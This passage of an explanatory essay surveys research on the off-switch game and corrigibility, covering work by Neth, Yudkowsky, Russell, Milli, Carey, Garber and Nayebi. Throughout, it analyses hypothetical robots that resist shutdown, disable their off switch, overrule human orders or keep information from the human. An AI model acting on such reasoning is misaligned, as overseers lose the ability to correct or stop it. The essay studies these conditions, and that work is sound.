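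Their second objection concerns method. Game theory studies rational players, and the human in the original paper is sometimes irrational. They therefore treat a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who may have the wrong goal. With some probability she maximises her true utility, and otherwise she maximises its exact opposite. Since she has only two options, maximising the opposite means picking the worse one, so any mistake fits this description. When she has the opposite goal, she is in effect the robot's opponent and loses whatever it gains.

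Rob can then find itself in one of four situations if it defers:

| | Alice answers correctly | Alice answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel is good for her | She allows it, and Rob gets the gain | She presses the switch, and Rob gets 0 |
| The hotel is bad for her | She presses the switch, and Rob gets 0 | She allows it, and Rob takes the loss |

Wängberg and colleagues conclude that Rob's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the hotel is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the probabilities that Alice answers correctly when it is good and when it is bad. Suppose she recognises 90% of good hotels and 70% of bad ones. For the first hotel, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 13.8, while booking at once is worth 10, so Rob asks.

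Subtracting the value of deferring from the value of booking gives the condition for booking without asking:

Pr(good) × Pr(she rejects a good hotel) × average gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(she rejects a bad hotel) × average loss

The left side is Rob's expected loss from her mistaken rejections, and the right side is the loss it expects to avoid through her correct ones. In the example these are 1.8 and 5.6, so asking is better by 3.8.

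Corollary 10, the paper's version of this condition, contains a slip. It requires the sum of two terms to be positive, but one term is minus the expected gain from good actions she allows, and the other includes the average utility of bad actions, which is negative. The sum can never be positive, so a robot that followed the corollary would never act without asking. The slip seems to come from the paper's main theorem. The theorem's statement uses the probability that she is right about a bad action, while its proof correctly uses the probability that she is wrong.

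The corrected condition separates two mistakes that a single error rate combines: rejecting a good hotel and letting a bad one through. For the second hotel, the probability that it is good times the average gain is 40.5, and the probability that it is bad times the average loss is 0.5. Even if Alice never lets a bad hotel through, Rob stops asking once she rejects more than about 1.2% of the good ones. Letting bad hotels through matters far less to Rob, because it thinks they are rare and only slightly bad.

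However, the claim to cover every pattern of error is too strong. The proof multiplies the probability that Alice answers correctly by the average gain from good hotels, which is valid only if she is equally likely to recognise a barely good hotel and a wonderful one. This isn't true of a noisily rational Alice. For the second hotel with β at 5, she recognises about 96% of good hotels and 72% of bad ones. Combining those rates with the other three numbers gives a value of 38.8 for deferring, which implies that Rob should book without asking. Averaging over each possible value of the hotel instead gives 40.2, so Rob should ask. The five numbers are therefore enough only when her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In the general case, Rob needs to weight each possible value by her chance of allowing it, as the original formula for Δ does.

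### How many wrong answers Rob can tolerate

Neth uses the simplest pattern of error, in which Alice's answer misleads Rob with a fixed probability ε whether the hotel is good or bad. Rob's calculation is the same whatever the cause. Alice might misjudge the hotel, or Rob might mishear a yes as a no over a poor connection. Alice might also lie to Rob or to herself, or give a false answer for strategic reasons.

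For the second hotel, a rational Alice made deferring worth 40.5. Wrong answers lose Rob the gain on some good hotels and land Alice with some bad ones, so the value of deferring falls to

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking when ε exceeds 0.5 ÷ 41, or about 1.2%. For the first hotel, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking at once is worth 10, so Rob keeps asking unless Alice's answers mislead it more than about 31% of the time.

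In general, the highest error rate Rob will tolerate is his incentive to defer to a rational human divided by the average absolute value of U_a. For a uniform belief from −L to G with a positive average, this limit is L² ÷ (L² + G²). The limit can't exceed one half, the rate at which her answers give Rob no information. If the belief runs from −1 to 99, the limit is about one wrong answer in 9,800.

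Neth anticipates the objection that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic. He replies that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because one only has to make Rob more confident. He is right, so if the human has any chance of making a mistake, Theorem 1's guarantee fails and some robots that are less than certain will not defer.

The 1.2% limit assumes that Alice is as likely to get an important answer wrong as a trivial one. The noisily rational Alice with β at 5 gives the wrong answer about the second hotel roughly 6% of the time, five times the limit, but Rob still asks her because most of her mistakes concern hotels she would hardly have minded either way. Whether a robot defers therefore depends on how often people make mistakes and on whether those mistakes are mostly about small decisions, as the noisily rational model assumes, or extend to large ones.

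Neth doubts that a designer could avoid the problem by building Rob to assume that Alice's answers are never misleading. Depending on the training method, this may not be feasible, and many practical tasks require an accurate understanding of human psychology. His example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive one another. An agent that gave no probability to misleading signals would play it badly, and Neth thinks it unlikely that anyone would use such an agent for critical work.

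## Why learning from the human need not mean obeying the human

In the off-switch game, Rob learns something about the hotel from Alice's answer, which also decides whether he books it. If she never errs, Rob would choose whatever she chose, so it makes no difference whether he listens to her or has to obey. Neth shows that this changes once her answers can mislead him. Rob may then want to hear what she thinks without being bound by it.

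### Hearing the answer and then choosing

In the hotel example, Rob believes the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answers mislead him 2% of the time, just above the rate at which he stops deferring, then deferring is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 = 39.68, slightly less than booking at once.

A fourth option would let Rob hear Alice's answer and still choose freely between booking and doing nothing. Neth puts its value at 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

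Suppose she says no. There is a 9.8% chance that she dislikes the hotel and says no (0.1 × 0.98), and a 1.8% chance that she likes it but says no by mistake (0.9 × 0.02), so a "no" is right about 84% of the time. But a hotel she dislikes loses her only 5 on average, while one she likes gains her 45. Booking after a "no" therefore adds 0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5 = 0.32 to Rob's expected utility, raising it from 39.68 to 40. So Rob books, even though it thinks she probably dislikes the hotel.

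| How often Alice's answer misleads Rob | Value of deferring | Value of hearing, then choosing | What a free Rob does after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | Obeys |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | Obeys |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 | Books anyway |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 | Books anyway |

Whether Rob has this fourth option depends on how the switch works. If pressing it cuts the power, Alice's answer takes effect automatically, and Rob can avoid it only by not asking. If pressing it sends Rob a message, Rob can ask, hear "no" and book anyway. Neth thinks this is no better than booking without asking. It may also be harder to notice, because with a 2% error rate Alice says yes about 88% of the time, and in those cases a Rob that listens behaves the same as a Rob that obeys.

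Neth accepts that Rob is rational by its own standards when it overrules an answer that is likely enough to be a mistake, and that the result is acceptable if Rob's prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions. The game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, but Neth argues that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard. He borrows an example from Russell's book, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that it would understand people's answer, goes ahead without asking.

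### Good's theorem and what it assumes

Good's theorem, the model for the argument that Rob should wait, can be written as an inequality. An agent has a fixed set of actions and is about to learn which one of several mutually exclusive findings is true. If f stands for an action and E for a finding, then

Σ p(E) × max E[f, given E] ≥ max E[f]

The left side is the value of learning first. After each possible finding, the agent takes the action that is then best, and the sum weights that action's value by the probability of the finding. The right side is the value of choosing now.

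The left side is always at least as large as the right, because the agent remains free to ignore what it learns. If Rob defers to Alice, it gives up that freedom, since it can no longer book after a "no". Good's theorem therefore favours listening to Alice over ignoring her, but it doesn't show that Rob should obey her in general.

It also makes assumptions that Neth thinks an AI might not meet. One is that learning is free, meaning it changes the agent's beliefs but not its options or goals. A proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants, and Rob might even have an incentive to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Neth mentions this but sets it aside, because his main doubts are about how the agent makes decisions and updates its beliefs.

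Good's agent maximises expected utility. Many people seem to give extra weight to the worst case instead, and designers might want an AI that does the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind, called risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability. Suppose the function squares the probability, a hotel is equally likely to be worth 40 or −100 to Alice, and her answers mislead Rob 10% of the time. If Rob defers, the result is 40 in 45% of cases, −100 in 5%, and 0 in the remaining 50%.

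An expected utility maximiser values deferring to Alice at 0.45 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 13, so it defers. The risk-weighted Rob starts at −100, adds 0.95² × 100 for the chance of getting at least 0, and adds 0.45² × 40 for the chance of getting 40. The total is −1.65, which is worse than the 0 it gets by switching itself off. Rob would rather not hear Alice's answer, even if it could choose freely afterwards, because it foresees that a "yes" would persuade it to book and might be wrong.

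Good's agent also assigns a precise probability to everything. When evidence is thin, some theorists prefer to let an agent hold a range, such as "between 30% and 70%". Neth points out that if such an agent dislikes ambiguity, it too will sometimes turn down free information. A referee suggested that designers could avoid building such agents. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity themselves, and that they would lose something if no AI could share that attitude.

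The assumption that looks hardest to meet is that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Updating correctly here means conditionalisation, or replacing each probability with the probability given what the agent has just learned. Neth cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that doing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as problems grow. Later work found that even approximating it is NP-hard. A capable AI would also know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong.

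Rob's hotel example shows why even a small doubt about how he will use an answer can matter. Suppose Alice is perfectly reliable, but Rob has a probability q of doing the opposite of what her answer supports. Learning is then worth 40.5 − 41q, the same formula as for misleading answers, and if q is above about 1.2%, Rob would rather book without hearing from her. Neth argues that for any nonzero chance of bad updating, there is some decision in which an agent should refuse free information.

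Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that current inference techniques cannot track the kinds of uncertainty one would want in a truly advanced system.

None of this shows how often a real AI would fail to defer. Neth admits that it might defer most of the time, and that nothing in a modern language model obviously corresponds to a decision rule. He replies that one failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect failures to be rare. That is enough to rebut a claim to have proved that an AI will defer, though it doesn't estimate the risk.

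### When the robot has another way to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name a different limitation in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

In a single round with a rational Alice, Rob gains nothing by disabling the switch and consulting a record of her tastes. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, asking her and consulting a perfect record both give Rob an expected utility of 18. But if her answers mislead Rob 10% of the time, asking is worth 18 − 26 × 0.1 = 15.4, while a record of her past bookings that misleads Rob 5% of the time is worth 16.7. Rob then does best to consult the record and disable the switch, so that Alice can't switch it off by mistake.

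In a game with more than one round, the robot has another reason not to obey a shutdown order. Once it is off, it can't learn anything more, so it gives up everything it might have done with better information. The one-round game can't represent this loss because it ends as soon as the human has answered.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who co-wrote "Corrigibility", built an objection on this point in *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment. In his example, an AI gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being the true one. No single outcome is nearly ideal for all three. The AI also believes that humans know which function is right, or at least act roughly in line with it.

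The AI begins to favour U₁. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, concludes that U₁ was wrong, and now considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely. It can carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and let the humans pursue what they want.

Suppose a perfect outcome under the true function is worth 100, a compromise is worth 50, a perfect outcome under the wrong function is worth nothing, and humans would achieve 60 without the AI. Guessing between U₂ and U₃ is worth 50 on average, the same as compromising, so the AI prefers to shut down and let the humans achieve 60. It can prefer this even if it believes humans are much less capable than it is, because they know what they are aiming for.

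Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option. The AI could avoid being shut down, gather all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it expects to identify the right function nine times in ten, and to achieve nothing otherwise, this option is worth 90, and shutdown is still worth 60. The AI therefore resists shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it can foresee that it will know more later. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn, which Yudkowsky calls being "fully updated", it has no reason to defer.

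Designers could try to block the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the true function by observation. But the AI was willing to shut down only because it believed that humans act on the true function, and if they do, watching them is informative. If the AI really can't learn anything more, it behaves as though the average of the remaining possibilities were its fixed goal, so it again lacks the off-switch game's reason to defer.

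A robot that learns by watching people may well remain uncertain about their goals. A lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) covers the case where the same action is best for two different goals. Suppose a robot thinks the goals equally likely. The first goal has one best action, the second has that action and another equally good one, and a rational person picks at random among the best. If the robot sees the shared action, it can raise its probability for the first goal only to two thirds, so it may never be sure which goal the person has. On Yudkowsky's argument, this remaining uncertainty doesn't help, because what matters is whether the robot expects to gain more by staying on than by letting the humans take over.

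Yudkowsky acknowledges a gap in the argument. If the AI's prior is good enough to lead it to the humans' real goal, then it is doing what they want when it refuses to shut down. He says that designers who knew how to write such a prior could switch the AI on, confident that it would turn out well. They want a working off switch because they don't know how to write one. If the prior leads to a different goal, the AI will resist shutdown much as a fixed-reward agent would, and it will also resist attempts to correct the rule by which it learns.

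### Russell's replies

Russell answered this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky, which appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on a blog that often covers AI risk. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.)

One reply treats the sixth option, "do nothing and keep observing", as just another action in the off-switch game. A robot that does this might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If it isn't certain that the human will approve, it should tell her that it would like to keep observing and give her the chance to switch it off. Russell says the objection fails unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

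This is Theorem 1 again, and it needs the same conditions. In the example above, the AI values staying on at 90 and shutting down at 60. A human who is rational in the game's sense and has one of the goals the AI considers possible would let it stay on. If the programmers press the button anyway, either the AI has misunderstood what they want or they have made a mistake. If the AI's prior allows for a serious misunderstanding, it has reason to stop. Otherwise, it can only conclude that the humans are wrong.

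Russell's other main reply addresses the blog's version of this argument, in which an AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. When humans try to switch it off, it asks which colour they like and then carries on. Russell objects that nobody should give an AI a prior in which humans certainly want paperclips and only the colour is in doubt. An AI with that prior is certain of a terrible goal, and everybody agrees that an AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off. He adds that small errors in the AI's final goal needn't matter, because if people get 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would be without the AI.

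Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it will stop learning once more evidence is no longer worth the effort, and it can predict when that will happen. He believes any learning rule people currently know how to state will settle on something far from human values. He agrees with Russell that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, and that looking for one is progress towards an AI that never needs correcting. But he denies that it is progress towards an AI that lets people switch it off.

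The blog's author suggests that Russell and Yudkowsky really disagree over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nothing can correct. That seems right. They mostly agree about what an AI would do given a particular prior, but disagree about how bad the prior is likely to be. Their exchange contains no evidence on that, but two earlier papers examined how obedience changes when the robot's model is wrong.

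### Robots that learn from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) compared robots that always follow orders with robots that treat orders as evidence of the human's goals. They noted that the off-switch paper had treated the robot's uncertainty in the abstract, whereas a real robot would have to learn about those goals from the human's behaviour. In their model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

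The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the human's order. Its "autonomy advantage" is how much more reward it gets for her, on average, than it would by always obeying. (The paper writes this as Δ, which here does not mean the incentive to defer.) The researchers prove that the best possible robot always obeys a rational human. If she isn't rational, the best robot sometimes disobeys her, and she is better off on average.

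They also ran simulations. At the start of each run, the computer randomly draws ten hidden weights, which represent what the human cares about. Each round offers ten new actions, each with ten random features, and an action's value is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights. The human is noisily rational with β equal to 2, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to order an action worth 2 more than another. The robot sees her orders but not her weights. It uses maximum likelihood to find the weights that would make her past orders most probable, then takes the action with the highest value under those weights.

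This robot did better than an obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the highest possible value as it learned. It also became less obedient, until it followed orders only when they called for the best available action. When the human made more mistakes, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by ignoring them. Yudkowsky's argument predicts much the same decline in obedience, and in these runs the human benefits from it because the robot's model of her is correct.

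The researchers then made the model wrong. Getting her error rate wrong didn't change what the maximum likelihood robot did, though it could change the behaviour of the theoretically best robot. Getting the features wrong mattered more:

| What the robot's model contains | Obedience compared with a correct model | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Extra, irrelevant features | Higher | Still better than blind obedience, and eventually as good as possible |
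| Too few features | Lower | Can be worse than blind obedience |

Suppose Alice cares about noise, and Rob has no concept of noise. Her choices then look partly random to Rob, so it relies on its own estimate of her preferences and overrules her. An order may even make no sense under the robot's model. The paper's example has three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so a robot that learns this way will never carry it out, however often she orders it.

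Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, then checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should have followed nearly all of them, so a low number is a sign that features are missing, and the robot goes back to obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that until then designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

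These simulations use an artificial human whose mistakes follow the formula that the robot assumes. None of the actions is a shutdown, and each round is independent of the last. The simulations are good evidence about which kinds of modelling error reduce obedience, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be with real people.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) adapts the same model to study shutdown orders given to a robot with a bug. The human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, when she chooses her orders. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from her orders. It can take a safe action, worth 1 to her, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

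The robot's formula is right nine times out of ten. The other time, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It doesn't suspect that the formula might be wrong. It calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever the human says.

| Robot's formula | θ | Chance | Best result for the human | Chance × result |
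|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, so the human would be better off without the robot. Carey then adds a shutdown order, worth 0, which the human can give after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage happens. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on anyway. Its formula makes shutting down wrong whatever the value of θ, so it treats the human's order as a mistake and learns nothing about θ from it.

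Theorem 1 still holds here, because its guarantee of a positive incentive to defer applies only to a robot with some doubt about the sign of U_a, and this robot has no such doubt.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can do well again. She always orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. A correct robot then gives her 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the robot cannot avoid the stage at which she can shut it down. If avoiding it is possible, the faulty robot does so, because it knows she might give the order.

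Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, but then the correct robot shuts down as well and never does anything useful. The second, in the spirit of Armstrong's indifference method, gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so tiny differences in reward decide what it does. The robot allows the shutdown if avoiding the button would lose it 0.01, but if avoiding the button would gain it 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button and the human loses 50.

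A defender of assistance games could say that the robot should have doubted its formula, and in this case that would work. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10% probability to the correct formula and expected the human to give a random order 1% of the time. A shutdown order would raise its probability that the risky action is worth −50 from 5% to about 94%, and the robot would shut down.

Carey answers that designers would have to foresee every error of this kind. A robot that allows for a sign error may still have the wrong prior or the wrong list of actions. Milli and colleagues' safeguard has the same weakness. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two different actions as one. When the human takes the better action, the robot can't tell it from the worse one, which it then performs itself. It predicts her perfectly during the trial period, so it passes its own check and repeats the worse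 action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders without noticing that it is disobeying.

Carey thinks a shutdown button should work even when other parts of the system are wrong, because people use it when everything else has failed. He proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the robot's prior, reward formula or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but his paper doesn't construct one.

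## When the human and the robot see different things

So far, Alice has always known how good the hotel would be for her, even when she gave Rob the wrong answer, but a real traveller may not know. If Rob has read that builders will be working outside her window and she hasn't, a sensible "yes" from her can be a worse guide than Rob's own guess.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, worked out what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. Russell is one of the six co-authors, and they presented the paper at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. (The first version, from November 2024, has a different title, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*)

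### The rules with private information

Chance first picks a state, which includes everything that matters to the decision, including Alice's preferences. Each player then receives an observation, a piece of information that depends on the state. Rob has the same three options as before, and Alice responds in the same way. Both players get one payoff if the action happens and another, zero in all the examples below, if it doesn't. The original game is the special case in which Alice learns from her observation what the action is worth and Rob knows nothing that she doesn't.

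A policy is a rule that fixes a player's choice for every observation the player might receive. A joint policy consists of one policy for Rob and one for Alice, and it is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected payoff. Optimal play is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before either saw anything. This is a demanding standard for real people, and Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard.

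Alice is still rational, but here that only means she makes the best choice she can with what she knows. The other assumptions are favorable: both players want the same thing, waiting has no downside, the game lasts one round, and each player knows the rules and the probabilities.

### A robot that shouldn't always ask

In the paper's main example, Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Rob has either "legacy" code, which works only on 1.0, or "modern" code, which works only on 2.0, and only he knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on 2.0.

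| Alice's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose Rob always asks. On version 1.0, the code's average payoff is −1, so Alice refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she allows it. The expected payoff is 1.

Now suppose Rob runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Alice answers as before, refusing on 1.0 and allowing on 2.0. The code runs in three of the four cases, worth 3, −1 and 5, so the expected payoff is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. No joint policy does better. If Rob asked only about legacy code instead, Alice would know the code was legacy, but Rob would have to run modern code without asking or not run it at all, and the payoff would be 0.75 either way.

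When Rob sees legacy code, running it is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. If Alice knew which, Theorem 1 would apply and asking her would be worth 0.5 more than running the code. But she doesn't know which code she is approving, and her rule blocks the legacy code when it works and allows it when it fails. Asking is therefore worth −0.5, while running the code is worth 1. Δ, the incentive to defer, is −1.5 even though Alice is perfectly rational.

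### When deference is guaranteed

Proposition 4.3 in the paper covers the case where one player's observation is redundant, meaning it gives no information about the state beyond what the other player has observed. If Rob's observation is redundant, there is an optimal joint policy in which Rob always asks. If Alice's is redundant, there is one in which Rob never asks.

Neither player has to know the whole state. If Alice and Rob have read the same vague review of a hotel, and Alice also knows her own tastes, Rob can leave the decision to her even though neither knows what the room is like. The proposition guarantees only that at least one optimal policy has this form. If the action is good in every state, for example, always asking and never asking are equally good.

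Garber and colleagues point out that the shutdown problem is most worrying for powerful AI systems, which may observe more than people do. As such a system learns more, it gets closer to never needing to ask the human, but it reaches that point only if it also knows what the human wants.

### Why more information can mean less asking

Garber and colleagues show that telling Alice more or telling Rob less can make Rob defer less, although the proposition suggests that either step would make Rob defer more.

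By Theorem 4.7, one arrangement of observations is at least as good as another, whatever the payoffs, exactly when designers could produce the second by blurring what each player sees in the first. This is reassuring because it means that better information, in this sense, never lowers the payoff of optimal play. Each player's observations must be blurred separately, apart from any random signal the players share, because combining their observations can help one of them. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two binary digits differ and −1 if they match. If Alice sees one digit and Rob the other, they can get 0.75 on average. If Alice sees only whether the digits match and Rob sees nothing, they get 1 on average, although together they know less.

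The theorem is about payoffs, not how often Rob asks. In a variant of the file example, Alice's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Alice's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Alice sees only the first digit of the version number, she allows the code on 2.0 and refuses it on either kind of version 1. Rob does best to ask about both types, and the expected payoff is 1. (An appendix to the full paper gives 2/3, but the paper's own diagram has the right figure.)

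If Alice sees the full number, she also allows the code on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average (a gain of 3 for type B and a loss of 2 for type A). For type A, asking is now worth 1/3 and running the code without asking is worth 2/3, so Rob runs it without asking. The payoff rises to 4/3, but Rob now asks half the time instead of always. Forcing Rob to ask every time would give 7/6, which is still more than Alice got when she knew less.

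Telling Rob less can have the same effect. In another example, Rob offers to fix the bugs in Alice's program but sometimes introduces new ones. Alice is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| Alice | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

When Rob asks, a novice accepts its help and an expert refuses it. If Rob can see how many bugs there are, it fixes them without asking only when there are many, since fixing many bugs is always good. If Rob can't tell "some" from "many", fixing the bugs in those two cases is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 1.75, so it fixes them without asking in both. Rob then asks a third of the time instead of two thirds.

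These games are complicated partly because a proposal carries information. In the first file example, if Alice knows Rob's policy, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But both reversals still occur when Alice ignores what she could infer from Rob's question. Garber and colleagues trace them to a more basic cause. New information lets the two players run the action in combinations of cases that they couldn't single out before, and the best new combination may require Rob to ask more often or less often.

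If Alice ignores what she could learn from being asked, knowing more can even lower the payoff, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in one small example. When she can't tell two situations apart, she says yes in both, and Rob screens out the bad proposals by switching itself off. Once she can tell them apart, she always refuses in one of them and loses the good proposals there too. Rob would then do better if she knew less, which gives it a reason to keep information from her.

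### Letting the two sides talk

To let Rob explain itself, Garber and colleagues add one round of messages, which both players send at the same time before Rob chooses. There is no penalty for sending a message. A larger choice of messages never lowers the payoff of optimal play, because the players can ignore the extra ones.

If Rob can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always asks Alice for approval. In the first file example, it only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". Alice then approves exactly the code that works, and the payoff is 2, the highest possible. If Alice can report everything she has observed, there is an optimal policy in which Rob never asks. She tells it her version number, which takes the same amount of communication as Rob's report, and Rob decides without her approval for the same payoff of 2.

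When a channel is too narrow for a full report, its effect is less predictable. Giving Rob more messages can make it ask less. In the paper's example of this, Rob's policy ties with always asking, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie, so the result stands. Giving Alice fewer messages can also make Rob ask less. In the paper's example, when Alice can send a one-bit signal, Rob asks 40% of the time, acts alone 20% of the time and otherwise switches itself off. Without her signal, Rob asks only 20% of the time, but it never acts alone and switches itself off the rest of the time. So a robot that asks less often doesn't always avoid shutdown more often.

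Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like these arise outside constructed examples and what happens in games of more than one round.

### Several robots, repeated rounds and built-in deference

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) put two robots in the off-switch game. Each robot can take one of two actions or let the human choose for it. The human plays a fixed strategy, picking well with probability p and otherwise picking the worst option. The paper calls the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both robots to let the human choose. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

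In one case, two robots share a payoff but are unsure which of two games they are in. If both take the first action, they get 3 in either game. If they take different actions, they get 4 or 1, depending on whether each robot takes the right one for that game. Suppose the two games are equally likely, and let p be the probability that asking the human leads the robots to the right actions. Asking is then worth 4p + (1 − p), which exceeds the safe 3 only if p is above 2/3. Working through the other options shows that both robots ask exactly when p is above 2/3.

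The pattern is less consistent when the robots may have conflicting interests. Dable-Heath and colleagues found conditions under which a robot becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less reliable. They call this effect counterintuitive and give no simple reason for it, having computed the equilibria numerically. They also assume that the human never adapts to what the robots do.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds and adds learning. In each round, the AI either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or checks. If the AI acts, she can't intervene. The main incentive result is that if the AI gains by acting alone more often, the human does not lose by it. This result assumes that the game is a "potential game", in which one shared function tracks any gain a player makes by changing its own behaviour. It also depends on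 a further assumption about the burden of asking.

If the two players have identical payoffs, as in the original game, the result follows almost immediately, since whatever helps one helps the other. The result is more interesting when their payoffs differ. For those cases, Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as specifications that a designer has to meet. In their grid simulation, an agent learns to ask when it nears lava that wasn't in its original training. It learns this from rewards and penalties, not from uncertainty about what the human wants.

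Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from the game with private information but doesn't rely on uncertainty to make the agent defer. The agent's reward has five parts: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Deferring has so much weight that no combined gain from telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proves that in one round this agent always waits, whatever each side has observed and however badly the human chooses.

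The proof holds because of how the reward is designed, and that design may lower the payoff. In the first file example, an agent that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75 if it can't tell Alice which code it has, but gets 2 if it can. Waiting also doesn't ensure that she benefits. To ensure that, Nayebi assumes that the human presses the switch whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

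When the agent has to learn its reward, the one-round proof still limits the chance of failure, but only if the learned reward is close to the intended one in every possible case. Nayebi also gives a result for many rounds and for agents that create other agents, and says the remaining difficulty is whether the training data cover enough situations. This is a version of the earlier problem with wrong priors.

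### Does an uncertain robot defer to a rational human?

In the first file example, Rob doesn't always defer to Alice, even though Rob is unsure whether the legacy code is good and Alice makes no reasoning mistakes. Because she can't see the code, she looks to Rob like someone who is more likely to approve worse actions than better ones, and a robot never defers to such a person.

A robot loses nothing by deferring to a rational human if she already knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her. It gains by deferring only if she knows something it doesn't that would sometimes change the decision. Both claims assume that waiting does no harm and that the robot and the human share a goal.

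Alice's average payoff is higher when Rob skips the question, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. A robot that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may therefore still be doing something she would object to. For example, the 1.75 does not include any value Alice places on having the final say.

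## The claim that the game proves AI will resist shutdown

Whether Rob leaves the off switch working depends on what it believes about the hotel, how well it expects Alice to choose, and what each of them knows. People who say the game proves that AI will resist shutdown leave out these conditions and invert the result. Half of their claim comes from the original paper's abstract.

### Where the retelling comes from

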